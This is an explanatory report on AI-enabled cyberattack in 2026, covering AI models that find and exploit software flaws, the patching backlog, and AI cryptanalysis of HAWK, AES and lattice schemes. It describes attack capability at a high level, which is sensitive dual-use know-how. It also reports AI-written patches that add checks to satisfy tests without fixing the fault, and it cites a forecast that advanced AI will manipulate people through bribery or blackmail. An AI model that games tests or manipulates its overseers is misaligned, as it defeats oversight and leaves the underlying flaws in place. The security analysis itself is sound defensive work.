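# Cryptography, Secure Hardware and Secure Operating Systems as Defences Against AI-Enabled Cyberattack

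## AI attackers and the defences considered here

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to show who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. Secure hardware and secure operating systems keep programs on a machine apart, guard secret data and limit how far an intruder gets after breaking in. Engineers designed these defences before modern AI, with human attackers in mind. Human attackers are expensive and get tired, and some of the defences relied on these limits, perhaps more than their designers realised.

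An AI attacker is a person or group attacking with AI, or an AI agent attacking with little human direction. Like any other attacker, it looks for vulnerabilities (flaws in software, hardware or design that an attacker can use) and turns them into exploits (working attacks). Both steps became fast and cheap in 2026.

### Attack capability in 2026

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a month of tests on a model that the company released in April only to selected partners. When a user told it to, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The team also asked models to build working exploits from Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier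 model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash the machine. Building one of the more elaborate Linux exploits from already public flaws took under a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

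Mythos Preview found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the rest of the machine), but several thousand scans did not produce a remote exploit because Linux has several layers of defence. Starting from an ordinary user account on the same machine, it exploited the kernel nearly a dozen times by combining two to four flaws. Outsiders could not check most of this in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

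Restricting access to such models delays attackers, though probably not for long. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that models anyone can download trail the best ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If that is right, models with roughly the abilities Mythos Preview had in April became freely available between August and November 2026. However, the same article reports that analysts at the credit-rating firm Moody's knew of no publicly documented criminal or state campaign on the scale that developers' own tests had shown to be possible.

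According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and researchers found most of them with AI help. VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, which has hardly changed.

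The 1.4% share offers only limited reassurance, because a steady share of a doubled total is still twice as many exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Google must be counting more narrowly than VulnCheck, since 1.4% of 100,000 would be about 1,400, but the trend matters more here than the level. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found real attacks concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. The low share does support the narrower claim that AI has so far helped people looking for flaws more than people exploiting them.

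### Why patching flaw by flaw falls behind

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a patch and release it, and then every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up these later steps.

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives companies and open-source developers access to its models for finding flaws, shows where the work piles up. Anthropic (2026) publishes running counts for the open-source part of its search:

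| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic describes human review as the step that sets the pace, and 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without any outside check.

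Critics reach a harsher conclusion from the ledger of individual findings that Anthropic keeps beside these totals. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these claims against the dashboard and thought some of them unfair. The 217 is a narrower count than the 629, neither figure includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. These objections are reasonable, but even on Anthropic's more generous figure, maintainers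 have patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

Some of the reports are also wrong or trivial, and sorting them takes the same scarce people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, assessed a batch of 34 of Anthropic's reports in November. According to VulnCheck, 19 were rejected, six were confirmed as low severity and nine were still waiting. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 by November. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. The rise is therefore a warning, because an attacker could also find a flaw while it waits.

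AI models already write patches too, with mixed results. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't otherwise change the program's behaviour. Few patches passed. Often a model blocked some ways of exploiting the flaw but not others, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying fault. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and later models may well do better, but the results still count against leaving patching to an automatic pipeline today.

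Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI to compare software versions and turn fresh patches into exploits. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws with known exploitation, and 107 days for the others. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of flaws and the Moody's data date from February 2026. Still, if faster patching were the only defence, the 87-day median would have to fall more than tenfold to reach a week.

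The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a general reason for the lag. An attacker's tasks, such as finding a flaw or writing a deceptive message, are easy to reduce to fewer and quicker steps. A defender's work is harder to shorten because it involves coordinating teams, checking alerts and repairing systems that other systems depend on. The report forecasts an advantage for attackers in the near term and an opportunity for defenders later. Carlini and colleagues hold a similar view and cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool.

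Another response is to remove whole classes of flaws instead of competing over individual ones. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe break memory safety, the property that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to use. A programming language that enforces memory safety prevents such bugs wherever it applies, including the ones nobody has found. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue for this approach in NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*. They write that neither restrictions on AI models nor automated patching will be enough, and that lasting protection has to come from how people build software.

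Carlini and colleagues draw a related distinction between friction and hard barriers. Many existing defences make an attack tedious but not impossible, and a model can work through tedious steps quickly without tiring. The researchers expect those defences to weaken and hard barriers to remain useful. The two can be difficult to tell apart. One of the researchers' examples of a hard barrier is placing the kernel at a random position in memory, but Mythos Preview repeatedly got past it by using a second flaw to learn the position.

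### The tools

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In secret-key encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. A phone that encrypts its storage works this way, so a thief who removes the memory chip finds only scrambled data. The method is fast, but two people must share a key before they can exchange encrypted messages, which is awkward if they have never met.

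Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. When a browser connects to a bank, they use public-key methods to agree on a new shared secret key over an open network, then switch to secret-key encryption for the rest of the visit.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to work out the input from its fingerprint or find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Well-run websites store a hash of each password instead of the password. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger is a hash of one finding, so Anthropic can later prove that it knew about a flaw on a given date without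 having to describe the flaw before a patch exists.

A digital signature is data made with a secret key. It lets anyone check who approved a message and whether the message has changed. Phones check the manufacturer's signature before they install a system update. An attacker who controls a café's wireless network can send a phone a fake update, but cannot sign it as the manufacturer.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the least familiar of these tools, let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove to a shop that a government-issued identity document puts them over 18 without showing their name or date of birth.

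Isolation means keeping programs apart so that breaking into one does not give an attacker access to the others. A phone's operating system, for example, prevents the weather app from reading the banking app's files. Cloud companies rely on isolation when they run many customers' programs on one physical computer.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program should do. The specification for a lift might include the rule that the car never moves while its doors are open. Testing tries some sequences of button presses, while a proof covers all of them. Formal verification is possible for real systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, though it has taken a great deal of human work.

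A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that should keep data secret even from the machine's owner and operating system. A hospital could use one to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the server's owner see them. Before sending anything, the hospital would ask for an attestation, which is a record, signed by the hardware, of which software it is running.

### A limit on any attacker

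Several of these tools promise something that patching cannot, namely protection whose strength does not depend on how clever the attacker is. The simplest case is guessing a key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so the number of possible keys is

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38.

Suppose an attacker can try 10^18 keys a second. That is generous, since the largest supercomputers perform roughly that many arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations. Trying every key would take

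3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years,

which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average the right key turns up halfway through, and that hardly helps.

Intelligence does not help an attacker with this search, because with a good cipher a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right key. With a million times more computing power, the search would still take about ten million years. The defender could cancel that gain by adding 20 bits to the key. Schneier explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that each extra bit adds very little work for the defender and doubles the attacker's. Ordinary computer security has no such imbalance, and the advantage there can shift between attacker and defender overnight.

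In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a general strategy for defending against machines far more capable than people on this kind of limit. They argue that a system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They also argue that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The checker for one established proof language is about 300 lines of code. People can therefore let an untrusted AI system write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as they control the checker and the specification.

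They also argue the converse. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This is logically sound given an exact specification, but it gives less guidance than it seems to, because an attack can exist and still be infeasible to find. For example, an attacker who guessed the correct 128-bit key would get in immediately, but guessing it is infeasible in practice.

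These defences limit attackers in two ways. A correct proof about a program rules out the forbidden behaviour entirely, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Encryption leaves a successful attack possible but makes it take too much computation, unless someone has a shortcut. People trust the ciphers now in everyday use because long public efforts to find a good enough shortcut have failed, not because anyone has proved that none exists.

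### Four conditions

Either sort of limit protects a real system only if four conditions hold: the mathematical problem is in fact hard, the code and hardware do what the design says, the keys stay secret, and nobody deceives the people and systems that rely on the tool. Schneier similarly argues that cryptography secures nothing without software, an operating system, hardware, a network, and users to configure and operate them.

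**Hard mathematics.** The estimate of 10^13 years assumes that the attacker has no faster method than trying keys one at a time. A shortcut that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64 would reduce the search to about 18 seconds at the same speed. Intelligence matters here because looking for shortcuts is mathematical research. Public-key methods are more exposed than secret-key ones because the published key and the secret key are mathematically related, and anyone may study that relation. AI has weakened some cryptographic designs this year, so Schneier's June 2026 statement that AI was not advancing cryptography is already out of date.

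**Faithful code and hardware.** Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption and signatures. Some of these weaknesses would let an attacker read encrypted traffic or forge certificates, the signed documents that websites use to prove their identity. All of them came from coding mistakes, not flaws in the underlying mathematics. Sound mathematics doesn't protect a system when a coding mistake lets an attacker skip the signature check, because the attacker then doesn't need to forge a signature.

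Formal verification is the direct answer to such mistakes, but a proof holds only if its assumptions do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is sceptical on this point, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real general-purpose AI safe, partly because any such proof would depend on assumptions about physics and the environment. A kernel or an encryption routine is a much smaller target, with a short specification and few enough assumptions to write down, but the same worry applies. Every guarantee has a trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold, and an attacker will look there first. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such place, a program that keeps cloud customers apart. The program was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in a part that has to handle raw memory directly, where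 the language's protection stops. The model could not build a working exploit from it.

**Secret keys.** Encryption with a 128-bit key reduces the problem of guarding a large amount of data to that of guarding 16 bytes. The key is much easier to guard, but an attacker who copies it from a backup or a developer's laptop can read all the data without breaking the cipher. Keys can also leak through side channels, which are physical effects of a computation such as its timing or power use. A key may even be guessable from the start. If a faulty random-number generator only ever produces 2^40 different keys, the attacker in the example above can try them all in about a millionth of a second. Secure enclaves exist largely to keep keys out of reach, and some specialised devices erase their keys when sensors detect tampering.

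**No deception.** Tegmark and Omohundro remark that it is quite easy to write a specification under which nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A system proven to meet that specification would still admit a caller who had talked an employee out of a password, because the password is a valid credential. They expect advanced AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they would rather have secure hardware enforce the rules for the most dangerous actions than leave those actions to a small group of people who could be manipulated. Machines can be deceived too. A signature shows which key approved a file, but a server that automatically signs whatever its developers' accounts send it will also sign a file that an intruder sends from one of those accounts.

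## AI attacks on the mathematics of HAWK, AES and lattice encryption

In 2026 Anthropic published two AI-made attacks on cryptographic mathematics, followed on 30 November by four papers about the mathematical problems that the new generation of public-key encryption relies on. The attacks were published eight weeks after Schneier wrote, in a piece posted on 2 June, that "AI isn't advancing cryptography, but it's changing cybersecurity." The public evidence mostly supported him at the time, since the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in cryptography libraries that spring were coding mistakes.

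Results like these matter because confidence in a cipher rests on a record of failed attacks rather than on proof. The strength of that record depends on how many capable people tried to break the cipher, for how long and with what tools. An AI model that can do research-level mathematics adds many new attempts at once, which makes some of the older records look like weaker evidence of security.

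### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key methods in wide use today. Public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers are called post-quantum cryptography. Many of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

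HAWK hides a very regular lattice behind a secret transformation, which an attacker must undo to forge signatures. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the underlying problem as recognising that two lattices are the same shape viewed in different ways.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses cryptographic standards through public competitions, in which designers submit schemes and others try to break them. It called for additional signature schemes in 2022. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK, which was the only lattice scheme of the nine. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on NIST's public forum, one participant quotes the agency's view that a main challenge for HAWK would be a fuller understanding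 of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found, developed and checked a better attack on a scheme that had withstood two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave project-management advice. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

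Anthropic summarises the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the bits to 64 would therefore divide the attacker's work by 2^64, not by two. Anthropic's estimates for the three versions of HAWK are below, with those for the larger two as reported by The Hacker News (2026). The figures for HAWK-256 are general estimates of work, and the others are counts of elementary logic operations.

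| Version | Best attack before | Best attack after | Work divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2^64 | 2^38 | about 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 4 × 10^12 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 8 × 10^31 |

The number of bits falls by between 28% and 41%, so "half" slightly overstates the reduction. The attack does roughly halve the size of the hardest subproblem an attacker has to solve, as the HAWK team confirmed.

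HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a weakened version for researchers to practise attacking, not for real use. Anthropic's program recovers a working signing key for it in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The two full-strength versions remain far beyond practical attack. At the 10^18 steps a second assumed earlier for key guessing, 2^108 steps would take about ten million years.

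The team nevertheless withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication. Doubling the scheme's parameters could have restored the intended strength, but HAWK's whole appeal was efficiency, and the larger version had no obvious users. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, somebody on the NIST forum had already pointed out that the largest existing version of HAWK was about as bulky as ML-DSA, NIST's existing lattice signature standard.

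Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an attack would follow if someone found one missing ingredient, and Mythos Preview found it. Van Gent calls this a modest step. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Another researcher reported an attack, made with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, that took a different mathematical route.

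The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and comes from applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That makes the result less impressive but, if anything, more worrying, because AI makes such thorough work easier. If two years of expert review missed a weakness like this in a leading candidate, similar weaknesses probably exist in schemes that fewer people have examined.

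### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other July result is about the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used secret-key cipher. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few designs have received as much scrutiny.

AES encrypts data by scrambling it with the key repeatedly, in steps called rounds. The version with 128-bit keys has ten rounds. One round is easy to undo, but each additional round makes the connection between input and output harder to trace. Since no known attack does much against all ten, researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Before July, the best attacks of the relevant type reached seven rounds. The new attack also reaches seven, but is 200 to 800 times faster.

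A 200-fold speedup is modest when measured in bits. It removes a little under eight bits of security, and an 800-fold speedup removes nearly ten, whereas HAWK-512 lost 42. The seven-round attack still needs about 2^89 cipher operations, which would take the machine in the earlier example about 20 years.

The attacker's need for data is a much bigger obstacle. The victim must encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, all under the same key. At 10^18 messages a second, this would take over a million years. Even then, the attacker would have the key to a cipher that nobody uses, because real AES-128 has three more rounds and the attack does not extend to them. Green traces the previous record to 2013, so in 13 years attacks have become more efficient but have not broken any more rounds.

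Nobody can run the full attack, so Anthropic ran a complete version only against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For real seven-round AES, it measured the components separately and projected the total. Green doubts that the on-paper speedup would fully survive once all the details were worked out, and he considers this result much less interesting than the one on HAWK.

In the first runs, the model kept concluding that no better attack could exist on such a well-studied cipher, and it tried to switch to easier targets. The researcher sent it a few blunt, non-technical messages telling it to look for something worth publishing. The key idea came three days later. Two researchers then checked it for nearly a month before they were satisfied that it was right.

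The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the stolen key signs messages. Practical attacks can usually be tested this quickly, so checking is easier for criminals, who only want attacks that run, than for the people who maintain standards. They also have to judge subtle claims that a cipher is slightly weaker than it looked, which requires scarce experts.

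### Less-studied designs

AES held up well partly because so many people had already studied it. Anthropic's preliminary results were more striking for LEA, a less famous cipher that is standardised internationally for small, low-power devices. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages, too many for the attack to be carried out in practice. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The other 11 rounds still protect LEA's users.

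Green argues that secret-key ciphers should withstand AI attacks better than public-key ones. Their designers can make them as messy as they like, which makes them hard for even a very clever attacker to untangle. Public-key cryptography needs a calculation that is easy to do but easy to reverse only with the secret key. The only known ways to achieve this rely on a handful of tidy mathematical objects. He thinks too few researchers have worked on even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

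Tests on a wider range of schemes give his argument some support. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that university researchers and Anthropic released in July, includes a harder tier of full-strength schemes, and each of the five models tested broke between six and 12 of them. In August, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) reported in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* that a largely automatic process had broken eight published constructions, including a lattice-based voting protocol that no longer protected voters' choices from someone coercing them. In every case the fault lay in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. A scheme can therefore be insecure even if its underlying assumption is sound, and research papers contain many schemes that perhaps a dozen people have read closely.

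The November papers concern the hard problems themselves.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

In a typical lattice problem, someone picks a point on a grid, moves it slightly off the grid, and publishes the result along with a description of the grid. The task is to find the original point. Anybody can do this by eye in two dimensions, but no known method does it in a reasonable time in several hundred dimensions when the description of the grid is badly skewed.

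An unstructured lattice has no pattern beyond being a grid, so describing it takes a large table of numbers. In 512 dimensions, the table has 512 × 512, or 262,144, entries. In a structured lattice, the table consists of blocks, and a fixed algebraic rule generates each block from its first row. The degree, n, is the size of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side of the table. With n = 256 and k = 2, the dimension is still 512, but the first rows of the four blocks, 1,024 numbers in all, describe the whole lattice.

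Structured lattices make keys smaller and calculations faster, so NIST chose them for two of its main post-quantum standards: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM and that Signal and iMessage use it. There was always a risk that attackers could exploit the structure too, but until November the most practical attacks did not use it.

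Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that does exploit the pattern. The news got out early because Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about it. Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The hash function worked as designed, but a hash can only hide an input that is hard to guess.

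### What a better growth rate means

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. The term describes how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. In polynomial time, the work grows like a fixed power of the size n, such as n^3. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is far steeper, and cryptographers want it for attacks because each small increase in n then multiplies the attacker's work. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the two. A typical example is n^(log n), where the power itself creeps upward as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and everything else left out, the three compare like this:

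| n | n^3 | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

Both standards use n = 256, but the 2^64 in the top row is not the amount of work needed to attack them. Growth rates are asymptotic, which means that they describe what happens as n increases without limit and leave out constant factors. Those factors eventually stop mattering as n grows, but they can make a large difference at any particular size.

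The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) worked out the resources the attack would need at the sizes people use. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry that formed as rumours about the findings spread. Several of them had seen the papers on 16 November.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. At n = 256 this is 2^64 raised to a power that depends on k and the hidden constants. The group tried to optimise the attack with help from AI models, and made assumptions that favoured the attacker. It found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.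 That power must therefore be at least 16 or so.

At these sizes the new attack takes 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. ML-KEM produces a 256-bit shared key, which an attacker could guess in at most 2^256 tries. The new attack is therefore far worse than guessing, and worse still than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. It also needs a large quantum computer, on which each operation takes far more resources than on an ordinary machine.

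The way ML-KEM and ML-DSA scale also helps protect them. The speedup appears as the degree n grows, but both standards keep n fixed and reach higher security levels by increasing the rank, which means the new attack needs more computation. ML-KEM-512 has a rank of two and ML-KEM-1024 a rank of four, both with n = 256. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme being standardised, does increase n from 512 to 1,024, but Ryan considers all these values far too small for the asymptotic advantage to appear.

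CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but cannot say whether they will make real systems easier to break or only refine the theory. In an addition to his blog post, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks much depends on whether anyone can reduce the heavy computational overhead that comes with rank. Anthropic told reporters that the finding had lowered its long-term confidence in both standards, though it still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

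The other three papers instead strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which the main attack does not affect. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the main unstructured systems would withstand quantum computers.

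A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of a system's security the harder the models tried. A year of computing counts for much more than an afternoon, but readers of a bare negative result cannot tell which it was. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. If companies did this routinely, AI could build up the record of failed attacks much faster than people have.

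### Attacks that follow from OpenAI's result

Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and came from a quite different AI result.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps. Better methods had reduced the exponent by a constant fraction, but the hypothesis held that the time needed would always grow exponentially with n. Researchers used it in many arguments that other problems are hard. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis by finding a subexponential method, one whose time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential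 in n.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new algorithm does more than search through every combination. For the version that achieves the main theorem, the threshold is 2^131071 variables or conditions. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle on which the method saves any time.

Code-breaking attacks that use the algorithm have the same problem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, presents one such attack on a family of structured lattice problems. The attack is not practical, and the paper states that the astronomical thresholds rule out any concrete size at which the new method would overtake the old ones. For now, these results remove a theoretical reason for believing in exponential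 hardness but do not reduce the computation needed to break any real key.

### Public testing or a warning

Anthropic describes its July results as "cryptography research working as intended", which is fair for HAWK. HAWK was only a candidate that nobody depended on, and the competition exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. Candidates were also failing late in the process before AI took part. In the competition that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Green adds that the timing is lucky, because the world is only now moving to new public-key methods and can still change its choices.

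The lattice result fits this account less well. It arrived after NIST had issued its standards and browsers had adopted one of them. Aaronson had wondered for years why practitioners accepted the risk of structured lattices when larger keys would have let them rely on a safer problem. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking them "why dance on the ledge?" and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. He wrote the piece before he had seen the paper, and its claim that structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers was too sweeping for problems of high rank. He also agreed that there was no imminent danger. But his basic complaint stands, because designers added structure to gain efficiency and that structure turned out to be exploitable.

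An early hint came in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024) records that Chen soon reported a bug he could not fix, which two other researchers had found independently. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) argued that the attack still mattered. Decades of attempts to break lattices with ordinary computers had failed, he wrote, but far fewer people had tried quantum methods, and there were certainly more results to find. This prediction has held up much better than his remark of June 2026.

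The two readings are compatible because the schemes had not all been tested equally. AES had withstood 25 years of attacks, and a week of intensive AI work reduced the security of a weakened version by less than ten bits. HAWK relied on a newer assumption, and 60 hours of work were enough to end its candidacy. Researchers had long studied attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers, but had spent less time on quantum attacks, and Anthropic's models improved only the quantum ones. In each case, the assumption proved weakest roughly where people had studied it least. A standard's age or number of review rounds is therefore a poor guide to its security by itself. It is better to ask who has attacked the exact problem it depends on, and with which kind of computer.

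These attempts were also not especially expensive. A government could spend $100,000 many times over on every scheme in use, and later models will get further for the same money. Anthropic says that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Surviving the AI attacks of 2026 is therefore useful evidence of a cipher's security, but the cipher will need to be tested again as models improve.

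On 2 December, the same week as the lattice papers, US security officials said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). NIST (2026) issued a statement about the implications of recent research the next day.

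## The undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 and the move to post-quantum encryption

Three US agencies issued the warning of 2 December: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The warning did not concern the lattice papers Anthropic had published two days before, but the companies involved confirmed this only on 5 December.

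### The statements of 2 to 6 December

The agencies' joint statement, on the NSA website, referred only to discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the AI companies, the agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat to this cryptography.

The same day, the NSA separately advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call that day.

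The timing caused confusion. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advice as a response to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin more carefully wrote that the connection was unclear, since the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

On 3 December NIST wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected that NIST's statement of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice work, which would mean NIST had not addressed the private findings.

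Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the US government but declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

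The next day Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people, who also described rules the NSA is considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and AI companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

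### Confirmed facts and open questions

The agencies and companies have confirmed that some deployed cryptography has mathematical weaknesses, that the post-quantum standards do not share them, and that the public faces no immediate threat. They have not said how serious the weaknesses are. A cryptographic weakness can be anything from a reduced security margin to a practical break. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits of security in July but remained far beyond practical attack, whereas researchers broke SIKE on a laptop in an hour.

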